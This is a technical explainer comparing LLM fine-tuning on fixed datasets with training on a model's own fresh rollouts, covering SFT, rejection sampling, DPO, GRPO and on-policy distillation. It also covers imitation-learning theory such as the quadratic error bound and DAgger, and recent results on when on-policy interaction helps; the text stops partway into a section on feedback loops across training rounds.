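# Training on a fixed set of trajectories versus training on a model's own fresh rollouts

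## Fixed training data and data from the current model

Developers train a large language model in stages. Pretraining fits the model to a vast body of text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a much smaller set of examples, chosen to bring out a particular behaviour, such as solving mathematics problems or following instructions. These examples can come from people, another model, or the model being trained. Developers can generate them once and use the same set throughout, or have the model write new ones as training goes on.

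A fixed dataset consists of trajectories generated before training and never replaced, so the model's behaviour during training doesn't affect the examples it sees later. When the current model generates the examples, each change in its behaviour changes the data used for its later training.

A *policy* is the model seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$, the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives the whole response the probability

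$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t),\qquad s_t=(x,y_{<t}).$$

The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything the policy has written so far. For an agent that uses tools, it also includes whatever the tools have returned. A *rollout*, or *trajectory*, is one complete sequence that a policy produces on a task. A *reward* is a number that scores the rollout. For example, it might be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, or the output of a separate model that predicts human judgements.

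### The two loops

Rejection sampling is a common form of training on a frozen dataset. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on fine-tuning, describes it roughly as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts and a way to score responses.
2. Have the starting model write many responses to each prompt. Successful recipes have used 10 to 30 or more.
3. Score all the responses and keep the best.
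4. Fine-tune the starting model on the ones kept, for one or more epochs (passes through the set).

The iterative loop has much the same parts in a different order:

1. Have the current model write responses to a batch of prompts.
2. Score them.
3. Update the parameters so that high-scoring responses become likelier.
4. Go back to the first step with the updated model.

An invented example shows how the two loops differ. Suppose the starting model checks its arithmetic in 5% of its solutions, and that solutions are right 80% of the time with a check and 50% without one. About 8% of the correct solutions then contain a check. The frozen loop trains on these same solutions in every epoch, so the share in its data stays at 8%. In the iterative loop, a model that has learned to check 8% of the time writes the next batch, and the share among correct solutions rises to about 12%. The share keeps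 growing over later rounds, and this growth has its own theory.

### Four ways of learning from a response

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given example responses. The loss is $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, averaged over the examples, and it treats every token of every example as correct.

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own rollouts instead of example responses. A reward function scores the rollouts, and the update increases the expected reward $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]$. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, introduced a widely used algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses to each question and computes each response's credit from the group's rewards.

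Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs: a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ to the same prompt. It compares the current model with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the starting one. Let $h_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the amount, on a log scale, by which the current model makes a response likelier than the reference does. DPO takes the margin

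$$m_\theta=\beta\,\big(h_\theta(y_c)-h_\theta(y_r)\big)$$

and minimises $-\log\sigma(m_\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how far the model may move from the reference. Nothing in this loss depends on who wrote the two responses, a point that *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts among DPO's advantages. The same formula therefore turns up in both loops.

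Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher, usually a larger one. The student may simply copy the teacher's text, in which case distillation is SFT on teacher responses. It may also learn from the teacher's full probability distribution $q(a\mid s)$ over next tokens $a$, which carries more information per position than a single token does. Matching two distributions requires a measure of the gap between them, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions:

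$$\text{forward: } D_{\text{KL}}(q\parallel\pi_\theta)=\sum_a q(a\mid s)\log\frac{q(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}$$

$$\text{reverse: } D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\parallel q)=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{q(a\mid s)}$$

Forward KL averages over the teacher's distribution and reverse KL over the student's, so they penalize different errors. For example, suppose a teacher gives two tokens 49.5% each and a third token 1%. One student spreads its probability evenly over all three, and another puts 98% on the first token and 1% on each of the others. The forward KL is 0.36 for the even student and 1.59 for the peaked one, which gives only 1% to a token the teacher gives 49.5%. The reverse KL is 0.63 for the peaked student and 0.91 for the even one, which gives a third of its probability to a token the teacher gives 1%. A student that matches the teacher exactly brings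 both to zero, so the direction matters when the student is too small to do that.

The direction of the KL and the source of the text used to compare student and teacher are separate choices, though a given direction is often paired with a given source. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the response and the teacher scores each token. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, built an algorithm with one setting for the divergence and another for the fraction of training text that the student writes, and tested student-written text with forward KL, reverse KL and mixtures of the two. The AI company Thinking Machines chose reverse KL. Its *On-Policy Distillation* compares the methods to ways of learning chess: reinforcement learning is playing without a coach and hearing only who won, distillation from teacher text is watching a grandmaster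 in positions a novice never reaches, and on-policy distillation is having each of your own moves graded. The worry about teacher text is that it may not cover the states the student reaches on its own, where one early error can make further errors more likely.

### Who wrote the data, and whether it is ever replaced

The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" describe whether the data came from the current model or from any other source. "Offline" and "online" describe whether new data arrive during training. The literature often merges these two distinctions.

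In the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) classify methods by where the trajectories come from. They count replayed traces from an earlier version of the learner as off-policy, and note that this classification is related to reinforcement learning's offline/online distinction but not the same. They caution that their labels are "dominant analytical assignments", not fixed properties of a method.

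Other sources use "on-policy" and "off-policy" inconsistently. *BPO* (2024), a paper on preference tuning, treats on-policy learning as a special case of online learning, which means a fixed dataset could never support it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes generating "on-policy data offline", meaning a batch that the model writes before training begins or resumes. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) calls DPO off-policy because it optimises over a static dataset without further sampling, which is the definition of offline. Lambert reports that datasets from around the release of Tülu 3, an open model, had to be "on-policy" only in the sense that some responses in a larger pool came from the model about to be tuned.

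Here, on-policy data means rollouts from the model as it currently stands in training. All other data is off-policy, including rollouts from the same model a thousand updates ago. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) notes that student rollouts are on-policy when collected but go stale as optimisation proceeds. Scoring them again with the teacher gives new feedback, but the states still come from an older version of the student. Adding one new student token to the end of a teacher's text doesn't make the data on-policy either, because the teacher wrote everything before that token.

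Combining the answers to the two questions gives four designs. In the table, $\theta_0$ is the parameters before training, $\theta_n$ is the parameters after $n$ updates, and $K$ is the refresh interval, the number of updates between rounds of rollout generation.

| Design | Policy that writes the data for update $n$ | Refresh interval | On-policy? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen teacher data | teacher $q$ | never refreshed | no | sequence-level distillation (SFT on teacher responses) |
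| Frozen data from the initial model | $\pi_{\theta_0}$ | never refreshed | at the first update only | rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) |
| Data refreshed each round | $\pi_{\theta_k}$, with $k$ the last refresh before $n$ | $K>1$ | at the first update of each round | iterative DPO |
| Data refreshed each update | $\pi_{\theta_n}$ | 1 | yes | Online RFT; GRPO with one update per batch |

Frozen data from the initial model is the design most likely to mislead. Papers call it on-policy or self-generated because the model wrote the data, but it is on-policy only at the first update, since the model then changes while the data stay fixed. *DeepSeekMath* compares two methods, RFT and Online RFT, that both train only on correct answers and differ only in that RFT samples from the initial model and Online RFT from the current one. On two benchmarks with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, they performed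 about equally early in training, but Online RFT did clearly better later. *DeepSeekMath* attributes this to the current model closely resembling the initial one at first, so that their samples barely differ. This explanation is plausible and is what one would expect from the definition of on-policy data.

Refreshing the data each round differs only in degree from refreshing it at each update. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes in a footnote that methods such as iterative DPO are, strictly speaking, only partially online because their data arrive in batches. Many implementations of reinforcement learning also make several updates on each batch. PPO (proximal policy optimization), from which GRPO descends, reweights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its probability under the policy that generated it, and clips the ratio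 to limit the size of the step. This corrects for some of the staleness, but the text in the batch still comes from the older policy.

Research on self-evolving agents draws nearly the same boundary. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) describes the process as a recurrence, $\Pi_{j+1}=f(\Pi_j,\tau_j,r_j)$, in which the next agent is a function of the current agent, its own trajectory $\tau_j$ and the feedback $r_j$ on that trajectory. The survey excludes static pipelines such as standard distillation, whose data don't depend on the agent's history. By this criterion, training on frozen teacher data is not a step of the recurrence, training on frozen data from the initial model is a single step, and only the two iterative designs take more than one.

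### Where the parameters enter the gradient

The difference between the designs is visible in the gradients. Each line below gives the direction in which training moves the parameters, that is, minus the gradient of the loss. (*DeepSeekMath* writes most of them in a common form and also divides by response length, which is left out here.) For SFT on a frozen dataset $D$, for RFT with a reward of 0 or 1, for DPO, and for forward-KL distillation on frozen text:

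$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SFT}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{RFT}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\big[\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)\big]$$

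$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{KD}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t\sum_a q(a\mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\Big]$$

For reinforcement learning on fresh rollouts:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The current parameters $\theta$ appear inside the brackets in every formula. In DPO they also set the weight of each pair, because $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ is smaller when the model already prefers the chosen response. But they appear under the expectation sign only in the last formula, where they determine which responses the model learns from. Iterative DPO uses the DPO gradient with pairs drawn from $\pi_{\theta_k}$, so its sampling distribution is fixed within a round and switches to the current parameters at each refresh.

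The formulas for RFT and reinforcement learning differ only in a subscript, and they are equal at the first update, when $\theta=\theta_0$. After that, their objectives differ. A model that fits RFT's data perfectly reproduces the initial model's correct answers in the same proportions, so in the arithmetic example the rate at which it checks its work settles at 8%. The reinforcement learning objective scores all correct answers equally, so any policy that is always right maximises it. Which of those policies training reaches depends on the path, including chance in early sampling.

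There remains the matter of whether training takes the derivative of the sampling distribution itself. Suppose the loss on a rollout is $\ell_\theta(y)$ and the current policy writes the rollout. The full gradient then has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\ell_\theta(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\ell_\theta(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\ell_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$$

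The first term on the right-hand side is the gradient of the loss with the rollouts held fixed. The second term accounts for how changing the parameters changes which rollouts occur, so it is absent when the training data is fixed. In reinforcement learning, only the second term remains, because the reward of a given response does not depend on $\theta$. This term is the policy gradient.

The gradient in on-policy distillation has both terms, but standard practice drops the one for the sampling distribution. Agarwal and colleagues sample from the student, hold the samples fixed and differentiate only the divergence measured on them, which they say keeps training stable and computationally efficient. Thinking Machines do much the same by crediting each token with the KL at its own position and ignoring its effect on later positions. They found that counting later positions, though more correct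 mathematically, brought no improvement. Song and Zheng note that MiniLLM keeps a token's effect on later text, so the term does not have to be dropped.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found open-source projects that estimate a KL penalty from the model's own samples and then differentiate the estimate directly. This accidentally drops the term that accounts for how the model's parameters affect which samples are drawn. For the most basic estimator, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the remaining gradient averages to exactly zero, so the penalty contributes only noise. In their small tabular test, the divergence rose even though the penalty was supposed to reduce it.

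Even the full two-term gradient measures only how a change in $\theta$ would affect the loss on rollouts from the current $\pi_\theta$. None of the gradients above has a term for what the updated model will generate in the next round, or for how training on that text will then change the model. The iterative designs sample a batch, treat it as given, take a step and sample again. Each round influences the next only through the data, and the optimisation does not account for that influence.

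## Theory: how errors compound and when interaction helps

*Distribution shift* is the mismatch between the states in a teacher's text and those a student reaches on its own. It can cause *compounding error*, in which errors grow along a rollout as one mistake leads to others.

The theory of both kinds of training comes from imitation learning, a field that developed through work on robots and game-playing programs. In imitation learning, the learner tries to do as well as an expert policy without seeing a reward. *Behaviour cloning* is supervised learning on the expert's recorded trajectories, so SFT on a teacher's responses is one example. Interactive methods let the learner act and then ask the expert about the states the learner reached. On-policy distillation is the language-model version of these methods.

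### The quadratic bound

Suppose a rollout has $H$ steps (tokens, for a language model), each earning a reward between 0 and 1. The expert $\pi^E$ always takes the same action in the same state. Cloning produces a learner $\hat\pi$ that disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states the expert visits. Two steps give the most this can cost:

1. Up to its first disagreement, the learner is exactly where the expert would be, so its error rate on the expert's states still applies. Adding that rate over $H$ steps, the chance of at least one disagreement is at most $H\varepsilon$.
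2. A rollout that contains a disagreement loses at most $H$ in reward.

With $J$ for expected total reward, multiplying the two gives

$$J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi)\le H^2\varepsilon.$$

For $H$ unrelated predictions, the expected number of errors would be $H\varepsilon$. The extra factor of $H$ arises because each prediction becomes part of the input to later ones. Ross and Bagnell proved the bound in 2010. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates it and points to problems where the loss grows this fast.

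Take $\varepsilon=0.001$, one error per thousand steps. A learner that never recovers from its first error is off course at step $t$ with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$. Summing over the rollout gives its expected number of steps off course:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big)=H-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\big)}{\varepsilon}.$$

A learner that is back on course one step after each error spends only $H\varepsilon$ steps off it.

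| Rollout length | Steps off course, no recovery | Steps off course, recovery after one step | Bound $H^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |

Making the rollout ten times longer multiplies the total error by ten for the learner that recovers and by about 75 for the one that doesn't. The per-step error rate is the same in every cell, so a test that scores single steps on expert trajectories would give these learners the same score.

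### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm that trains the learner on the states it actually reaches. They called it DAgger, for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows:

1. Collect trajectories from the expert and train a first policy to copy them.
2. Run the current policy on the task and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far.
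5. Train the next policy on the whole collection and go back to step 2.
6. After the last round, keep whichever policy did best on validation.

In the early rounds of DAgger, the expert can take over at random steps so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states a better policy would never reach. DAgger adds new data every round and keeps all the old data, so by the late rounds most of its training data is off-policy.

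Its guarantee depends on *recoverability*. Let $u$ be the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine handing control from the expert to the learner one step at a time: the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes. Moving the handover one step later changes a single action, in a state the learner reached. That changes the expected reward by at most $u$ if the two disagree there, and by nothing otherwise. Adding up the $H$ changes gives

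$$J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi)\le u\,H\,\varepsilon',$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the learner's error rate on its own states. If the expert can put things right within a step or so, $u$ is about 1 and the cost is linear in $H$. If one error ruins the rollout, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound is quadratic again.

The learner must still make $\varepsilon'$ small, which is difficult because the states change whenever the policy does. Ross and colleagues allow for any change in the states between rounds, even one chosen by an adversary. They use a "no-regret" learning method, whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. After roughly $uH$ rounds (ignoring logarithmic factors), at least one policy in the sequence has an error rate on its own states close to that of the best single policy on the pooled data.

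The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have. $\varepsilon'$ may also be larger than cloning's $\varepsilon$, since the learner's own states may be more varied than the expert's and the correct actions in them harder to learn.

In the experiments, the extra states helped the learner recover from mistakes. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a controller cloned from a human driver did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly all alike and taught it little about recovery. A controller trained with DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, never fell off the track after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because its expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the demonstrations never showed how to get unstuck.

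Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on handwriting recognition, where the model reads a word letter by letter and uses each predicted letter to help predict the next. This is the closest of their tasks to text generation, and it showed the smallest gain, from 83.6% of letters correct with cloning to 85.5% with DAgger. The previous letter was only a small part of the input, so a wrong prediction had little effect on the next one.

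### When cloning is already as good

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. In practice, a developer has a certain number of demonstrations, and it's not obvious that cloning makes worse use of them than an interactive method would.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, studied this for tasks with a finite set of states $\mathcal S$, where the expert may behave differently at every step. With $m$ demonstrations, no learner can guarantee a shortfall below the order of $|\mathcal S|H^2/m$, even if it may act for $m$ episodes and query the expert as it goes. Cloning a deterministic expert achieves the same rate, so interaction does not improve the worst-case rate.

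The hard cases are states the learner has never visited. It doesn't know what the expert would do there or where any action leads, and the proof builds a task in which the learner can't recover from a wrong guess. Rajaraman and colleagues also point out that cloning is perfect after one demonstration on Ross and Bagnell's example of quadratic loss. The example shows how much loss a given error rate can cause, but not that cloning has to make those errors.

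Counting states is of little use for text, where nearly every prefix is new. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead measure difficulty by the size of the policy class $\Pi$, the set of policies the learner can represent. An expert is *realizable* if it belongs to $\Pi$. They analyse cloning with the log loss, which is the SFT loss. If the expert is deterministic and realizable, and the total reward of a rollout lies between 0 and $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

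$$J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}.$$

$H$ does not appear in the bound. For example, if $R=1$, as for a maths problem marked right or wrong, and the logarithm is 100, then 80,000 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.01, whether the solutions are 100 or 10,000 tokens long.

The missing factor of $H$ came from the first step of the two-step derivation, which bounded the chance of any disagreement by $H\varepsilon$. The older analysis then bounded $\varepsilon$ by about $\log|\Pi|/m$, which doesn't improve with longer trajectories because the steps within one trajectory are not independent. Because SFT maximises the probability of whole trajectories, Foster and colleagues could bound the chance of any disagreement directly by about $\log|\Pi|/m$, without the factor of $H$. This chance is the same whether the expert or the learner is acting, since the two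 behave identically until they first disagree, so moving from the expert's states to the learner's adds nothing to the bound.

The result requires that $\log|\Pi|$ not grow with $H$. This is reasonable for a transformer, which uses the same weights at every position. If each step has its own policy, as in the tasks of Rajaraman and colleagues, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $H$, and the rate is again quadratic if there is a reward at every step. Interaction can then help if the expert recovers well from mistakes.

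With shared weights, interaction can't in general improve on cloning's guarantee. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and easy recovery ($u=1$), where each step can earn a reward of up to 1. No method, interactive or not, can guarantee a shortfall below the order of $H/m$ on this task, and cloning already achieves that order.

Language models usually sample their tokens, and the guarantee is weaker for stochastic experts like these. With $m$ demonstrations, the shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, so halving it takes four times as many instead of twice as many. Here too, the matching lower bound applies to interactive methods.

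Foster and colleagues also varied $H$ in experiments, giving the learner the same architecture as the expert. For a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap to the expert stayed flat or shrank slightly as rollouts got longer. The gap grew in a task of closing brackets in the right order, which was the task closest to language generation. They attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity rose with $H$. I find that explanation believable, but it means the effects of length and difficulty may be hard to separate for real text.

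These results don't explain why developers often report that on-policy distillation beats SFT. Three papers from 2026 each offer an explanation by dropping or changing an assumption.

### An expert the student cannot represent

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, drop the realizability assumption. They also treat a whole response as a single action, so $H=1$ and errors cannot compound across steps. Any advantage of interaction in this setting must therefore come from something other than reducing compounding errors.

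Their hard case has three possible responses to each prompt. The expert nearly always gives $y_1$, which is correct but which the student cannot produce. The student can produce $y_2$ or $y_3$, only one of which is correct, and the expert gives that one with probability $1/C$. Almost every demonstration is therefore useless to the student. In general, $C$ is the largest ratio between the probability that the best available student policy gives a response and the probability that the expert gives it. The theorem states that for any method learning from $N$ demonstrations there are tasks where the expected shortfall is at least of the order of

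$$\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{C\log|\Pi|}{N}\Big\}.$$

For a realizable expert that is also optimal, $C=1$. With $C=1{,}000$, one demonstration in a thousand contains information the student can use. If the student instead generates $y_2$ itself and queries the expert's probability for it, a single query shows whether $y_2$ is correct, because the probability is $1/C$ if it is and 0 if it isn't.

However, an expert's probabilities are not always a good guide. Zhang and colleagues write the expert's score for a response as $\alpha$ times the reward, plus a remainder for everything else the expert prefers, such as brevity. If a student policy's average score is within $\epsilon$ of the best, and its average remainder is at most $\delta$ above that of a good reference policy, then its average reward is at most $(\epsilon+\delta)/\alpha$ below the reference policy's.

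They illustrate this with points in a plane, where a point earns a reward if its vertical coordinate is at least 0. The expert's points are centred on $(-2,2)$. If the student's centre must lie on the line $x=0$, minimising reverse KL puts it at $(0,2)$, and 97.7% of the student's points earn the reward. If the centre must lie on $x=y$, minimising reverse KL puts it at $(0,0)$, and only half of them do. Neither student can represent the expert exactly, but only the second has to trade reward for a closer match to the expert's horizontal position, which doesn't affect the reward.

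Their finite-sample guarantee replaces $C$ with a similar ratio for the base model, which is likely to be smaller because the student starts from that model. The algorithm behind this guarantee samples responses from the base model only once and has the expert score them, so the data is fixed. The proven advantage therefore comes from having the student write and the expert score, not from regenerating the data.

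Zhang and colleagues first tested the realizable case. They trained experts by reinforcement learning (GRPO), then taught the starting models to imitate them, by SFT or by on-policy distillation. The models had 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and the tasks were Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and DeepScaleR. SFT matched the expert on all three tasks, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster to train. SFT on data from other sources did much worse. On GSM8K, that data came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves over 95% of the problems. Training on its solutions also lowered the student's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than 2 points, compared with at most 0.5 with the realizable expert.

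These results support the claim that SFT suffices when the student can represent the expert. They are weaker evidence that realizability itself is the reason, because an expert trained from the student's own base model probably also writes much like the student. Separating the two explanations would require an expert of the same size with a different training history. The experiments also didn't include on-policy distillation from the experts the student can't represent, so the claim that interaction helps in that case rests on the theorems and on other groups' results.

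A further test compared two 7-billion-parameter teachers for the same 1.5-billion-parameter student, using on-policy distillation with both. The student's average score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with one teacher and to 27.1% with the other. The estimated bound $(\epsilon+\delta)/\alpha$ was smaller for the better teacher, as the theory predicts, though the test included only two teachers.

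DAgger's early successes also fit this account, because its learners almost certainly could not represent their experts. The learners were linear functions of image features, while the Mario expert was a planner with access to the game's internal state.

### A noisy expert

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, keep realizability but give the learner a flawed version of the expert. At each step the expert acts properly with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise draws its action from a noise distribution $\nu$:

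$$\pi^E_\eta(a\mid s)=(1-\eta)\,\pi^E(a\mid s)+\eta\,\nu(a\mid s).$$

The learner has access only to the noisy expert $\pi^E_\eta$, but its target is the clean expert $\pi^E$. The motivating case is a teacher that occasionally makes a mistake in a long chain of reasoning.

In a recorded demonstration, a noisy action affects every step after it. If each action is noisy independently with probability $\eta$, all $H$ steps are clean with probability $(1-\eta)^H$, and in the worst case only fully clean demonstrations are informative. If the learner acts and the noisy expert only gives feedback, the noise corrupts individual pieces of feedback but doesn't change the trajectory.

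The theorems make this precise. Let $D$ be the target for the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart the learner's and the clean expert's distributions over whole rollouts are. Under a condition that keeps the noise from concentrating on actions the policies rarely take, cloning needs on the order of

$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{(1-\eta)^{H+2}\,D}$$

demonstrations, and Sriraman and colleagues prove that some exponential dependence on $H$ is unavoidable for any offline method. Their interactive algorithm, NAIL, needs about $H^2\log|\Pi|/((1-\eta)^2D^2)$ rounds even without that condition. With 1% noise, the factor $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$ is 2.8 at 100 steps, about 24,000 at 1,000 and over $10^{43}$ at 10,000. Over the same range $H^2$ goes from $10^4$ to $10^8$. So the interactive guarantee is far better for very long rollouts, but not necessarily for short ones.

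Both results assume that the learner knows $\eta$ and $\nu$, which is unrealistic. For a deterministic expert with limited, spread-out noise, a variant of NAIL needs neither, and its guarantee doesn't depend on $H$.

The first experiment used small transformers that add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out each intermediate result. With a clean expert, most methods worked, and cloning learned fastest. In the noisy version, each token had a 20% chance of corruption, and every token after the first corrupted one was noise. SFT learned nothing, and neither did standard on-policy distillation, even after more than a million interactions with the expert. Only the versions based on NAIL succeeded, reaching perfect accuracy.

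The difference was in how the student generated its rollouts. Standard on-policy distillation samples them, while the NAIL versions always take the student's most likely token, which keeps random sampling errors out of the states where the expert gives feedback. Interaction alone was not enough. The noise also suited the theory about as well as it could, since a single error made the rest of a demonstration worthless.

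Sriraman and colleagues then distilled Gemma 3 1B into a 270-million-parameter model on GSM8K. They varied the teacher's sampling temperature, which sets how random its outputs are. The "clean" expert sampled at temperature 1 and had 59.89% accuracy, while the noisy one sampled at temperature 4 and had 0%. Every interactive method clearly beat SFT with the clean teacher, but the student learned from the noisy one only when trained using NAIL with reverse KL. The student is much smaller than its teacher, though, so Zhang and colleagues would predict the clean-teacher result even without noise.

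### An expert whose values are simpler than its actions

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, ask what the learner needs to represent. An expert's policy can be complicated for reasons unrelated to reward. If several actions are equally good, the expert may choose among them by a complex rule, and a learner that copies the policy has to learn that rule. The expert's *value function* $Q^E(s,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the expert. It does not depend on how the expert chooses among equally good actions.

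The assumption is that the learner's class of value functions $\mathcal Q$ contains the expert's value function, $Q^E$. The learner never sees rewards or values, only the expert's actions in the states it queries. The algorithm, OVI, builds a policy one step at a time. For step $h$, it runs the policy learned so far to collect states and queries the expert for an action in each. It then alternates between finding the function in $\mathcal Q$ under which the expert's actions most outperform the learner's and shifting the learner towards actions to which this function assigns high values. Once the expert's advantage is small under every function in $\mathcal Q$, it is also small under $Q^E$, so the learner must be earning nearly as much reward as the expert.

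To come within $\epsilon$ of the expert's reward, OVI needs a number of queries of the order of

$$\frac{H^5Q_{\max}^4\log A\,\log(|\mathcal Q|/\delta)}{\epsilon^4},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $A$ is the number of actions and $Q_{\max}$ the largest possible total reward. The size of the policy class has dropped out. The price is a much worse dependence on $H$ than cloning has when the expert's policy is realizable.

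Demonstrations alone can't achieve this. Viano and colleagues construct two-step tasks where $\mathcal Q$ contains only two functions, yet any offline method needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states. On the same tasks, OVI needs one query in a state the expert doesn't visit. Even with interaction, knowing the reward function is not enough, because it doesn't specify which actions lead to the rewarding states. The table shows when tasks with more than one step can be learned from a manageable number of samples, meaning a number polynomial in $H$, $1/\epsilon$ and the logarithm of the class size.

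| What the learner can represent | Demonstrations only | Queries in the learner's own states |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function | no | no |
| The expert's value function | no | yes |
| The expert's policy | yes | yes |

Viano and colleagues trained experts on four standard control tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each. They then shrank the learners' layers from 64 units down to 2. Cloning and DAgger both did well at full width but got worse as the network shrank. A simplified version of OVI did best at every size and still performed well at the smallest. Since DAgger is interactive too, these results suggest that in these tasks interaction helped a small network most when the learner aimed for the expert's reward instead of its exact actions.

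None of the experiments used a language model. Standard on-policy distillation matches the teacher's token probabilities, so it is closer to DAgger than to OVI, and whether it gets any of this benefit is an open question.

### Two views of the same comparison

Zhang and colleagues and Sriraman and colleagues disagree about whether on-policy distillation beats SFT when the teacher was trained by reinforcement learning and the student has the same architecture, a case that matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues find that SFT does as well. Sriraman and colleagues take it as an observed fact that on-policy distillation does better, and they attribute the difference to noise because the student can represent such a teacher.

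Zhang and colleagues have stronger evidence for their position than Sriraman and colleagues have for theirs. Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison on three tasks. Sriraman and colleagues cite Agarwal and colleagues and Thinking Machines for their premise but don't test it on language models. In their clean test with a representable expert, the results on the modular addition task match Zhang and colleagues' findings.

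The setups also differ in ways that could allow both to be right:

- **The starting point.** The experts of Zhang and colleagues began as the student's own base model. A shared architecture guarantees only that some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher, and SFT from a distant starting point may not find it.
- **The amount of data.** Zhang and colleagues had plenty of demonstrations, with five expert solutions per question and 327,680 training problems for Countdown. A difference in how efficiently the methods use data would show up more clearly with few.
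- **The target.** Zhang and colleagues ask whether the student matches the teacher as it is, mistakes included. Sriraman and colleagues want it to match a better policy that the teacher only approximates.

Because of the difference in target, the negative result also can't rule out a noisy teacher. Standard on-policy distillation failed in the noisy addition task just as SFT did, so the two can perform equally even when the teacher is noisy. The direct evidence favours Zhang and colleagues when data is ample and the teacher is competent and derived from the student's own base model. A fairer test of the noise explanation would keep such a teacher, vary its sampling temperature and the number of demonstrations, and include a student that generates its rollouts with greedy decoding.

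## Theory: how small tendencies grow over repeated rounds

Compounding error happens within a rollout. Training in rounds adds a feedback loop between rollouts, because the updated model generates the next batch. A habit that appears in a few rollouts can then appear in more after each update.

### The odds model

Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction $p$ of a model's rollouts. A filter, such as a check on the final answer, keeps a rollout with the behaviour $w$ times as often as one without it. The developer fine-tunes the model on what the filter kept until the model shows the behaviour as often as the kept data do. The new share is

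$$p'=\frac{wp}{wp+(1-p)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'}=w\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

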